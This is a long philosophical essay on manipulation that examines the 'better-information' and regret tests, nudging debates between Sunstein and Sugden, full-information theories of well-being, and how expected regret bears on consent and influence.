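A choice may pass the test on one of these readings and fail it on another. Suppose the doctor describes the operation accurately but hides that the hospital pays her a bonus for each one. No further fact about the operation would change the patient's mind, but he might refuse in disgust if he heard about the bonus. The judge in the prosecutor example is the reverse case. She knew exactly how the prosecutor had chosen his evidence and still convicted, but she would have acquitted half of the people she convicted if she had known the facts.

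The political theorist Robert Goodin used a version of the test in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980). He defined manipulation as power that someone exercises deceptively and "against the putative will" of the people subject to it, where "putative" means presumed. Friends who plan a surprise party deceive their guest, but they don't manipulate her under this definition because they can presume that she would not mind.

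Robert Wechsler, in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, objects that nobody can safely assume what the public wants, and that people do not know about secret manipulation and so do not resist it. He would count any deceptive use of power by officials as manipulation. Yet he also says that only the people a cover-up protects support it, so he is willing to presume the public's will in at least some cases. A more serious problem is that Goodin's second condition could refer to the outcome or to the method. The heart patient may want the operation but not want his doctor to lie about it. If his presumed will includes a wish not to be deceived, nearly all deception goes against it, and the second condition adds very little to the first.

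### A test for designers

In *Ask a Behavioral Scientist*, Nir Eyal applies this idea to technology companies with a "regret test". Designers should ask whether people would still do what a product encourages if they knew everything the designer knows, and whether they are likely to regret it. To find out, the company asks a representative sample of users. Eyal calls getting people to do what they don't want to do "coercion". But nobody threatens a user who signs up for a service because its designer hid the price, so "deception" or "manipulation" would be a better word.

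In *Cancel the New York Times?*, published on his website Nir and Far, Eyal applied the test to a newspaper subscription. Signing up took seconds, but to cancel he had to click through several screens and then either phone during business hours or spend several minutes turning down offers from an agent in an online chat. He guessed that a significant number of people would not subscribe if they knew this beforehand.

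Eyal leaves companies to decide how many objectors are too many, though he thinks half is clearly too many. He also suggests that the test can be inexpensive, since usability experts sometimes learn enough from as few as five people. Five may be enough to find a confusing button, but if a fifth of all users would object to a design, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five would.

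A choice can also pass the test even when the company has treated its customer badly. A reader who loves the newspaper might subscribe even if she knew about the chat agent, but the company would still make it needlessly hard for her to leave.

### Good choices and bad methods

The test is about the choice, and manipulation is a way of bringing a choice about. The table combines the two questions.

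| | She or he would keep the choice if better informed | She or he would reject the choice if better informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest method** | The heart patient hears a full and balanced account and has the operation. Nothing more that he could learn would change his mind. | A doctor recommends a drug on the best evidence available. Later trials show that it shortens lives, and the patient would have refused it had he known. |
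| **Manipulative method** | A teacher manipulates a student into taking a class. It opens up new careers, and she would have chosen it herself had she known that it would. | Iago convinces Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful. Othello would not have killed her had he known the truth. |

Failing the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The choice of the patient who took the drug fails it, but his doctor only made an honest mistake. The student was manipulated even though her choice passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the source of the student's case, also describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. She might well approve of that choice if she knew everything, but it still seems that Irving should have helped her another way if he could.

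A defender of the test could reply that the better information should be about the influencer's aim and method. The test would then give the right result for the drug, because learning that his doctor was honest would give the patient no reason to refuse it. It would also count the teacher's influence as manipulative if the student would have walked out on discovering what he was doing. But she might be annoyed with him and still want the class. Open manipulation is a bigger problem for this reply, because Janice, who cancelled her trip to Brazil, could see that her father was making her feel guilty and cancelled anyway.

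In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, David Enoch distinguishes between two values, and the distinction helps to explain these results. Non-alienation is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say over what one does. When Enoch breaks his diet for a fancy dessert, he has the final say but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away despite his protests, he keeps to his diet but loses the final say. The better-information test is at most a test of non-alienation. Suppose a man waits until after a good dinner to discuss holidays because he knows his partner gives way more easily then. Enoch thinks the man falls short of respecting her autonomy, even if she will enjoy the holiday more than the one she would have chosen before dinner.

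### Why coercion passes the test

A robber points a gun at a woman and demands her wallet. If she knew everything relevant, including that the gun is loaded and that he has shot people before, she would still hand it over. In the notation above, c(O, K) = c(O, K*), so her choice passes the test even though the robber coerced her.

Suppose a woman hands her wallet to a robber who points a gun at her. If the gun is a toy, her choice fails the test, because she would keep the wallet if she knew. Her choice passes if the gun is real, yet most accounts of coercion treat the two robberies alike. The test separates threats by whether they work through a true or a false belief, which has little to do with whether they coerce.

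Imagining a robbery without the threat changes the victim's options as well as her information. She would keep her wallet, but many innocent proposals would also fail a test that asks what the person would do without them. An employee who works overtime for extra pay would not do it without the pay, yet the employer who offers it does not undermine her decision. To distinguish the employer from the robber, we need a baseline against which to compare their proposals, and giving the target more facts does not supply one.

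Raz distinguishes interfering with a person's options from interfering with how she decides, and the test can therefore detect at most the second. The robbery victim reasons well, but the robber has left her with terrible options. Enoch gives a subtler example, in which an employer keeps a worker by making sure no other job is available to him. The worker may know exactly what his employer has done and sensibly decide to stay, but his decision is much less autonomous than it would otherwise have been. A doctor who threatened to stop a patient's pills, and also lied that no other doctor would prescribe them, would interfere in both ways.

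### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

All of this assumes that there is one definite answer to what a person would choose if better informed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein seem to need such an answer when they say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They hope to improve decisions that people would not have made with complete information, full attention, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control.

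Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that when Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", they use the phrase in two senses. In the first, people themselves recognise their mistake. Thaler once noticed that his dinner guests were spoiling their appetites with cashew nuts, so he took the bowl away, and they thanked him. In the second, the judgement is the one people would make if they were perfectly rational and informed. Sugden's example is Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years, believing it to be sensible, until he has a heart attack. A nudge towards eating less fat might have been good for him, but he had never judged his diet to be a mistake. According to Sugden, the first sense respects people's own judgement but covers few cases, while the second covers many cases but is paternalistic.

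Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that he and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism about means. A satnav is paternalistic in this way because it chooses the route but lets the driver choose the destination. He also thought Sugden had underestimated how many people admit to weakness of will. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some issue with self-control.

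Sugden's rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), pointed out that Sunstein had asked about any issue "large or small", which set the bar very low. It suggested counting how many people use devices to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that let gamblers lock themselves out, and they used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one user in 900 each week, or at most about 6% in a year. This is far below 70%, but many of the firm's customers may have had no problem with gambling, and some of those who did may not have wanted to stop.

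Their more important disagreement concerns Thomas, a seriously ill man whom Sunstein invented. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. If his doctor advises it and stresses what he could lose without it, he has it and is content. If his doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it, he refuses and is equally content. To describe him, we have to add a third term, f, for the way someone presents the choice:

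- c(O, K*, f₁) = operation
- c(O, K*, f₂) = no operation

Thomas chooses differently under each presentation even though both give him the same full information, so asking what he would choose if better informed does not tell his doctor which presentation to use. Sunstein accepts that "as judged by themselves" does not give a unique answer here. He argues that the criterion still rules out nudges whose results people dislike, and that for the rest we can study people's welfare directly or see what informed people choose when they have to decide actively. Sugden doubts that even Thomas's later contentment is stable. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might see a medical website that presents the facts the other way and wish he had refused.

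Some preferences are more stable than Thomas's. In one of the experiments on advance directives, defaults changed what people chose for particular treatments but not whether they put comfort or longer life first. *What I Really, Really Want* (2025) similarly argues that some of people's existing preferences deserve special status as "true preferences" and that nudgers should try to discover them. We could also make the test stricter, so that a choice passes only if the person would keep it under every fair presentation of the facts. Thomas's choice would then fail however his doctor presented them. She would learn from this that she is largely making the decision for him, though she still wouldn't know what to advise.

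### The fully informed self

Philosophers have developed the most demanding version of the test as a theory of what is good for a person. The simplest such theory is that something is good for a person if they want it. But people often want things because they are misinformed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together.

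Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings all the relevant available information to mind. A smoker who did this often enough might lose the desire for cigarettes.

Some theories hold that what is good for me depends on what I would want if I were fully informed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how these theories grow more demanding. My informed self must be more intelligent than I am, because facts are not enough if I cannot understand them. He must also have experienced the lives open to me, because I cannot fully know what a life is like from a description. And he must be rational enough to work out how to get what he wants. By then he may be very different from me. If I am an uneducated labourer and he has learned to love proving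 theorems, his desire for a hard mathematical problem is little evidence of what would be good for me.

Peter Railton's 1986 theory is meant to avoid this. Railton asked what a person's fully informed self would want that person to want in their actual situation, not what the informed self would want for itself. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, whatever he would like to drink himself.

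We can turn Railton's theory into a test of influence by asking whether the target's informed self would want her to make the choice. But Shemmer points out that the informed self needs some standard for giving advice. She might want leisure for herself and hard work for the target simply because she likes to see the target suffer. We could require the informed self to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

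### Can anyone be fully informed?

In 1988 David Velleman objected to Brandt that a person has to represent facts to herself in some form, and that the same facts may give her different desires depending on how she represents them. The order in which she learns them could matter too. Someone who vividly imagines a life of luxury and then a quiet life in a village may find the village dull, but if she imagines the village first, she may find the luxury wasteful. If so, what a person would choose could depend on how the information is presented, even when it is complete.

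Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. He and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could have all the experiences that full information requires and then compare them. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's work, explains the difficulty with an example. A person can try liquorice ice cream and then peach and decide which she prefers, because eating one does not change her tastes. It is harder to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of complete insensitivity, because to appreciate either life fully, she would have to be the sort of person who lives it. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but does not prove her impossible.

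Rosati also objects that, even if such an adviser existed, the actual person might have no reason to listen. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* argues that desire-based theories are attractive because they judge a person's life by goals that are not completely alien to her. A fully informed adviser may reintroduce alien goals. Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to see how this makes them feel. Her adviser needs that empathy to be fully informed, and so may want her to be gentler. But the woman may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of herself would order.

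Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motives. If the blunt woman would like to be a kinder person, her adviser is appealing to something she already cares about. This reply does not help if she has no such ideal.

Shemmer raises a similar problem about an informed self who converts to a religion. The facts permit the conversion but do not require it, and the actual person would be unreasonable to convert too. Shemmer concludes that what the informed self can reasonably want for the actual person depends on what it could reliably convey to her. This makes the informed self resemble an honest, better-informed friend more than a judge with access to every possible life.

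### When one more fact makes a choice worse

Learning one more true fact can make a person's choice worse when they still lack other relevant facts. Suppose that the heart patient has chosen North Hospital for his surgery because it is near his home, and that the death rates below reflect how well each hospital treats its patients.

| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
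| North Hospital | 40 deaths in 800 (5%) | 2 deaths in 200 (1%) | 42 deaths in 1,000 (4.2%) |
| South Hospital | 16 deaths in 200 (8%) | 16 deaths in 800 (2%) | 32 deaths in 1,000 (3.2%) |

If he learns only the overall death rates, he will sensibly switch to South. But North is safer for him whether he is high-risk or low-risk. Its overall death rate is higher only because it treats more high-risk patients. If he then learns the rates for each group, he will switch back, so his original choice fails the test with some added information but passes it with more. A friend who wanted him to go to South could exploit this by telling him only the overall rates.

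To use the test, we need to say which information counts. Norlin points out that if "full information" meant everything a person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know, Rosati might accept the resulting theory. That theory would not require one adviser to appreciate incompatible lives. But it still wouldn't tell us which facts to use when someone has influenced a person's choice, since that person may be capable of learning a great deal that the influencer never knew.

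For that purpose, a narrower comparison seems best. We can ask what the target would have chosen if the influencer had corrected any false statement and added the relevant facts that he knew and that she was relying on him to provide. Some legal tests have a similar form. We can judge whether the heart patient would have agreed to surgery if his doctor had told him about the 8% risk, and we don't have to imagine him living every possible life to do so. The friend who knew both sets of hospital figures has to add the second set, but the doctor who recommended the drug in good faith has nothing to add. This comparison will miss some manipulation, because the student might still have chosen the class and Janice might still have cancelled her trip. It also doesn't settle what Thomas's doctor should emphasise if she tells him everything.

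## What later regret shows, and what it does not

The better-information test depends on what a person would have chosen in a situation that never arose. Her actual attitude later is easier to discover, because we can ask her. If the heart patient says a year after his operation that he wishes he had refused it, we may suspect that his doctor influenced him improperly.

His regret is stronger evidence for this suspicion if patients rarely feel the same regret after honest treatment. Suppose that 1,000 people have an operation and that doctors lied to 100 of them about the risks. Suppose also that patients regret the operation only if it goes badly, which happens to one in ten in both groups. Then 10 of the people who heard a lie and 90 of the others will regret the operation. One in ten of the patients with regrets heard a lie, the same proportion as among all 1,000, so a patient's regret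 does not change the probability that doctors lied to him.

### Regret after a sound decision

Schroeder (2018), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, discusses a case devised by Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, A or B, and you don't know which. If you block their shaft against the floodwater, all ten live. If you block the other, all ten drown. If you block neither, nine live. Blocking a shaft at random would save five on average, so you block neither. Afterwards you learn that the miners were in shaft A and think, "I should have blocked A." You now know more, and blocking A would have saved one more life, but you still decided well.

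In *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, Howard imagines selling a lottery ticket to a butcher for $20. The ticket has a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars, so it is worth $10 on average and the sale is a good one. The ticket then wins. Howard thinks the seller's regret is warranted even though selling was not a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson holds that regret is warranted only when someone has made a mistake. On either view, the regret does not show that the butcher did anything wrong.

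Regret can also come and go while the facts about the decision stay the same. *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent* (White, 2017) describes an academic who stays late to finish an article. He may be pleased with that choice when the article wins him a fellowship, and regret it years later when he sees what it did to his relationships. White thinks such changes can be informative because regret sometimes reveals what a person cares about. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens refuses to consider a relationship with a colleague. He discovers how much she mattered to him only when she tells him, much later, that she has imagined a life with him. He learns something about himself from his heartbreak, but it is not evidence that anyone manipulated him.

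### Contentment after indoctrination

Likewise, a person's contentment does not prove that nobody interfered with her choice. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock therapy that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards she may sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thought this irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist was justified. Howard (2015) explains in *Transforming Others* that if we ask the psychiatrist why she will be glad, he may be able to say only that he will have treated her, which explains what causes her approval but does not justify anything.

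Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. Other people help shape everyone's values, including those of a pianist whose parents made her take lessons. She may now have her own reasons for valuing music, which she can defend without mentioning the lessons. Her approval of the lessons therefore counts for more than an attitude someone simply implanted.

Indoctrination can produce regret as easily as contentment. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Hinchman imagines that you are about to join a cult that will "reprogram" you to hate your parents. You still love them, so you plan to spend a week showing them that you do. You know you will later regret the week, but that regret has no bearing on whether the plan is a good idea.

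People can also become content with a bad situation without anyone indoctrinating them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for those that people unconsciously adjust to fit the few options they have. Howard takes an example from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs as a child to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. He may really have come to love clowning, or he may have persuaded himself that he wanted the only career his father had left him, and his contentment would look much the same either way.

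Not all contentment with an unusual or difficult life is adaptive in this sense. Critics of the idea, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, object when people use it to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. Elster's definition concerns how a preference came about, so we can doubt the clown's contentment without first deciding whether a comical walk is worse than an ordinary one.

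### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make decisions by asking what they will be glad of later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should. She uses "glad" to mean preferring, all things considered, that things went as they did, which need not involve feeling happy.

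She then applies this reasoning to the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, who could have a cochlear implant that would enable him to understand speech. If he grows up without one, deafness will shape his character, interests and friendships. His parents will love the person he has become and will not wish that he had turned out completely different. They might therefore reason as follows:

1. If we do not give him the implant, we will be glad we made that choice.
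2. Therefore, we should not give him the implant.

Harman thinks this is bad reasoning, even though the parents' later preference would be reasonable and would not depend on a false belief. One sign that the reasoning is bad is that they would also be glad if they chose the implant, so it supports both choices. Harman argues that being glad either way does not make both choices reasonable, and gives the example of a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. She would love the child and be glad she had it, and she would also be glad if she waited, but it does not follow that having a baby at 14 is a reasonable choice.

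Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you will be in no worse position to judge, then you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs are always meant to be true, and the truth about a given matter does not change. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. The parents of a deaf 20-year-old love a particular person whom deafness has helped to form, but the parents of a baby do not yet love their child in that way, so they cannot use their future preference as a reason now.

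Asking which choice would make a person more glad does not help. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and only just manages. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. But if she had the child, she would be far more glad that she did than she could ever be about a prudent decision not to have it.

Harman concludes that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually evidence for it, but not if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, from love and attachment, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. None of these exceptions applies to her evening's work on the paper. A cult recruiter who promises "you'll thank me for this" may be right, but the new member will probably become attached to the group and find her old life hard to imagine, so her gladness would not be good evidence for joining.

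Harman also believes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, and that Stevie's parents ought to choose the implant. Howard and many deaf people reject this view. Harman's argument against the parents' reasoning requires only that they have no obligation to prefer refusing the implant, so it does not depend on this view.

### "You'll be glad I did it"

Parents say something similar to their children about piano lessons. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended this kind of justification as "future-oriented consent", in which parents bet that their child will eventually see they were right. Howard finds this attractive because it makes parents think about what the child will actually value. But parents' decisions also shape what the child will value. The clown's father should not have broken his son's legs, even if he correctly predicted that the boy would later approve.

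Howard's solution is to compare the attitudes that would follow from each option. On this view, a decision made on someone's behalf is justified if we can reasonably predict that the person will reasonably be glad of it, and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Applied to two of the cases, the comparison works like this:

- **The clown.** If his father breaks his legs, he may be glad, but his gladness may be adaptive. If his father leaves him alone, he will be glad and there will be no such doubt. The comparison favours leaving him alone.
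- **Stevie.** He will reasonably be glad whether or not he has the implant. The comparison does not settle the matter, and his parents must decide on other grounds.

The second result depends on Howard's view that Stevie's mother can reasonably think that going without an implant makes some goals harder for Stevie to reach but doesn't reduce his options. People who think deafness does reduce his options will suspect that his contentment is adaptive too.

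Howard's comparison concerns people who are entitled to decide for someone else, as parents are for a small child. It does not excuse the teacher who manipulated a student into taking a class, because the student was entitled to decide for herself. She is glad she took the class and would have regretted missing it, but this shows at most that the teacher was right to recommend it. Similarly, in Howard's example of a father who gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child may welcome the money without thinking the father was right to risk it.

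### Choices that change the person who makes them

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we cannot make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be. In Howard's summary, an experience is epistemically transformative if you can find out what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be you, including your priorities and values. Having a child can be both. Before such an experience, you cannot know how good it would be for you, and you do not know what you will care about afterward.

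Reports from people who have already made the choice are weaker evidence than they may seem. Paul points out that when parents say they cannot imagine life without their child, this shows only that they now find the alternative hard to imagine, not that having a child was good for them.

Howard still thinks it can be rational to give expected regret some weight. The main example comes from research by Miles Little on people with recurrent lymphoma who had very strong chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own stem cells. Beforehand, such patients often thought the only alternative was death, and so felt they had no choice. Afterwards, a significant number said they would not consent to the treatment again. Little suggested doctors should talk to patients about what they may come to regret.

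A patient who hears this could use it in several ways. She could reject any option she might regret, but she might regret refusing the transplant too. She could compare how intense each regret would be, but she cannot know this without having the experiences. She could also compare how often similar patients regret each option, which would be more informative, but Howard worries that this is impersonal, since a doctor or a judge could do the same calculation for her.

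Howard prefers a fourth approach. The patient has had chemotherapy, so she thinks she knows what the pain of the transplant will be like. Learning that others came to regret the transplant makes her realise that the pain may be beyond anything she can imagine and may change what matters to her. She might then seriously consider palliative care for the first time. She may still choose the transplant, but she will know how little she can foresee about it.

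This gives doctors a good reason to mention other patients' regrets, but it does not permit them to decide for her, because they are unlikely to know what she will value later if she cannot know it herself.

### Keeping a resolution under pressure

Some philosophers use expected regret to explain when people should stick to their plans. They often start from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two. The money would arrive in the morning, and you would not have to drink the toxin to keep it. It seems you cannot form the intention, because you know that by noon you will have no reason to carry it out.

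Michael Bratman, who discusses the puzzle in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, compares it with ordinary temptation. One of his examples, in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), is a woman who decides in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink heavily, and that she would regret doing so afterwards.

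| | Would you regret carrying out the intention? | Would you regret abandoning it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking the toxin | Yes | No |
| Having only one drink | No | Yes |

According to Bratman's no-regret condition, you can form a stable intention only if you expect the pattern in the bottom row. Once the woman is at the party, she will think that her morning self was mistaken. Bratman argues that she can still have a reason to keep her resolution and stop at one drink, because people also care about governing their own lives over time, though other concerns may outweigh this one.

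The no-regret condition can help someone who expects pressure. Suppose the heart patient decides on Monday to refuse surgery, knowing that his doctor will sulk on Tuesday. If he expects to give in and then regret it by Wednesday, he can treat his change of mind as a temptation and hold out. But this reasoning does not apply if the doctor gives him important new evidence on Tuesday. Bratman allows that someone who finds conclusive reasons to change a plan would be merely stubborn to keep it.

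The condition gives no such protection against influence with lasting effects. If the doctor could make the patient permanently anxious for her approval, he might never regret giving in. The cult example raises the opposite problem, because you will permanently regret the week with your parents and yet can perfectly well intend to go. Hinchman therefore replaces the regret you expect with the regret you would feel in an imagined future where you still make sense of things as you do now. From that future, you would easily understand why you trusted your intention to visit them. This solves the problem in the cult example, but it relies heavily on your present outlook, which somebody may already have manipulated.

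### Foreseeing a change in what one wants

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, defends a mathematical relative of the no-regret condition. Let Des₁(X) be how desirable X seems to you now, and Des₂(X) how desirable it will seem later. His principle of Desire Reflection requires that

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)],

where E₁ is the average you now expect, weighted by probability. You may foresee that your tastes will change. What the principle forbids is wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want to have an orange for that lunch instead.

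Someone who violates the principle may lose money for nothing. Suppose a stall will bring you orange juice in two days unless you change the order. Today you would pay 10 cents to switch to coffee, but you know that tomorrow you would pay 10 cents to switch back. You could end up paying 20 cents and still getting juice. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and refuse the first switch, but he still finds such predictable reversals worrying.

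Harman's 14-year-old is a counterexample to the general principle, because after having the baby she would reasonably prefer to have had it. Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, that new evidence alone should not make your desires shift in a predictable direction. He supports it by imagining a friend who starts with your beliefs and values and then learns something more. The friend is not allowed to tell you what it is, but can advise you what to do. Surely you should take the advice, and your better-informed future self is like this friend. A salesman may also know more than you, but he does not share your values, so the argument gives you no reason to defer to him.

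The weaker principle gives people a way to detect improper influence in advance. Suppose a woman thinks that buying a share in a holiday flat would leave her £2,000 worse off, and a company invites her to a presentation. If the presentation will only give her evidence, and she will weigh it properly, her possible later estimates, weighted by probability, must average −£2,000. She might have a one-in-four chance of deciding that the share would make her £1,000 better off and a three-in-four chance of deciding that it would leave her £3,000 worse off, since 0.25 × 1,000 − 0.75 × 3,000 = −2,000. If she is certain that she will come out wanting to buy, no matter what she hears, she must expect something other than evidence to change her mind, and she has good reason to stay at home. According to *Desire Reflection*, a blog post on Arntzenius's argument, principles like his are plausible only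 under "no-knocks-on-the-head" constraints, which presumably exclude changes of this kind.

This way of detecting influence misses steering by selective evidence. The prosecutor who chose a slanted test could not change the judge's average belief, but he still got twice the conviction rate that a perfect test would have given. The principle also does not rule out all foreseeable regret. Before the flood, you expect that blocking shaft A would save five miners. Afterwards you will know that it would have saved either ten or none, which is still five on average. Your estimates satisfy the equation, yet you can be sure that you will wish you had blocked one of the shafts.

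### Mispredicted regret and how sellers can use it

All this advice assumes that people can predict their regrets. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) compared predicted with actual regret in four studies. In one, students overestimated how much more they would regret narrowly losing a contest than clearly losing it. In the other three, subway passengers overestimated how much more they would regret narrowly missing a train than missing it by a wide margin, and how much more they would blame themselves. Passengers who had just missed a train reported no more regret than those who had missed it by longer. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

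Missing a train is a small matter, and people do not always overestimate the regret they will feel. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports that people who made reasonably high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. But students who received higher marks than they expected felt marginally more regret than they had predicted.

These errors matter because other people can exploit them. For example, a lottery ticket might cost £2 and have a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning £1,000, so a buyer can expect to lose £1. A woman who would never find out whether a ticket she didn't buy had won has no reason to buy one. But if the lottery draws postcodes instead of ticket numbers, her neighbours would certainly tell her if hers had won. If she thinks missing the prize would feel as bad as losing £2,000, her expected regret from not buying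 is equivalent to losing £2. That is more than the £1 she can expect to lose by buying, so buying seems the better choice.

| | Average result of buying | Average result of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| She would never learn that she had missed a prize | −£1 | £0 |
| She would learn it, and predicts regret as bad as losing £2,000 | −£1 | −£2 |
| She would learn it, and the regret would really be as bad as losing £500 | −£1 | −£0.50 |

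The bottom row shows how overestimating regret can cost her money. The organisers can bring this about without telling her anything false. Their choice of postcodes makes not playing slightly worse for her, much as a sulking doctor makes refusal slightly worse for a patient. If they also encourage her to overestimate her regret, they cause her to make a mistake, which is manipulation on Noggle's account.

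Reminders can have a similar effect. Schroeder describes a doctor, Crystal, who is ranking training programmes. She prefers two others to the most famous one, but ranks the famous one first. If she chose another programme and it went badly, constant reminders of the famous one would make her regret not having tried it. Schroeder does not think Crystal is being irrational, but the example suggests that a company could make people expect more regret by ensuring they keep hearing about what they turned down.

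The ProLife Alliance, which campaigns against abortion, tells women that many "bitterly regret" the procedure and that few regret having their babies. Howard replies that research has not supported the claim that a substantial number of women regret their abortions. Social norms also make it easier to express regret about an abortion than about having a child, so comparing what women say about the two could mislead. Expected regret can be a legitimate reason to give, but anyone who appeals to it should give accurate rates of regret for both options.

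### When regret is good evidence

Suppose we tell each of the 1,000 surgical patients what their doctor knew and said, then ask whether they object to how the doctor obtained their consent. If 60 of the 100 patients who were lied to object, along with 9 of the other 900, then 60 of the 69 objectors, or about 87%, were lied to. An objection is far better evidence of a lie than general regret about the operation, because the question is about the doctor's method and the patients know what it was.

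Why a person regrets a decision matters more than whether she regrets it. Howard borrows an example in which 80% of the people who buy a certain car later regret it. The dealers may have hidden how fast the car loses value, or petrol may have become more expensive after the sale. Anyone who surveys regret among car buyers, patients or users of AI systems has to ask for the reason.

Later regret is especially informative when it follows new information about how the person was influenced. If a patient begins to object only after learning that his doctor left stroke out of the list of complications, he is unlikely to be objecting just because he had bad luck. But when manipulation is open, the person may have nothing new to learn. Janice knew all along that her father was making her feel guilty about her trip to Brazil. If she objects a year later, it may be because she no longer feels guilty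 and can judge his behaviour more calmly. Her complaint also deserves to be taken seriously, although it is harder to distinguish from a change of mood.

Finally, the person should judge by values that nobody has altered in the meantime. A former cult member who regrets joining may have changed her values twice, once when she joined and again when someone persuaded her to leave. Her complaint is more convincing if the recruiter's methods also conflict with what she cared about before she met him.

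Howard suggests that regret may be more reliable than contentment, because people adapt to their circumstances and tend to avoid blaming themselves. If many people regret a choice despite this, something may well be wrong with it. Psychologists have not studied this difference much, but it fits the invented survey, in which 40 of the patients who heard a lie did not object even after learning about it. Checking what a doctor tells her patients is a better way to find out whether she deceives them than counting how many complain.

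## Why such influence is wrong, and when it cancels consent

The doctor who lied about the operation wronged her patient even if he recovers and never complains, but philosophers disagree about why. Noggle pointed out in 1996 that even if lying is wrong because it deceives people, that doesn't explain what is wrong with manipulation that deceives nobody.

A good test for any answer is the case of Tonya, whose friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Suppose he tells her that all their friends will drop her if she goes back, which he knows is an exaggeration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that Irving's act was not wrong on balance but was still pro tanto wrong, since it would have been better to help her without manipulation. A good explanation should fit both judgements or give a reason to reject one.

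### Harm and knowing less

People often manipulate others for their own benefit and at the target's expense. Manipulation can keep someone in an abusive relationship or draw them into an exploitative contract, and politicians who use it systematically may weaken democratic institutions. But Irving's exaggeration probably keeps Tonya safe, so if harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, he would have no reason to look for another method. Few if any philosophers defend the view that only the harm is wrong, though many would agree that harming the target makes manipulation worse.

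Cass Sunstein makes a different argument, based on welfare, that applies even when the manipulator means well. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), he argues that manipulators replace people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who are likely to know less about those lives.

For example, suppose Tonya picks the better of two options 80% of the time, Irving picks the better one for her 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 38% of cases (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), and she will be right in about 63% of those (0.24 ÷ 0.38). If he successfully manipulated her every time they disagreed, he would make her worse off more often than better off, even though he is usually a good judge.

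However, her judgment may be much worse while her partner is begging her to come home. If she is then right only half the time, Irving will be right in 70% of their disagreements. He is also supporting a decision that she made herself. Sunstein's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust well-meaning manipulators in general, but a weak objection to Irving.

### Does manipulation undermine autonomy?

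Sunstein also argues on Kantian grounds that manipulation deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy. Many philosophers agree, but Tonya decided autonomously to leave, and Irving is helping her carry out that decision.

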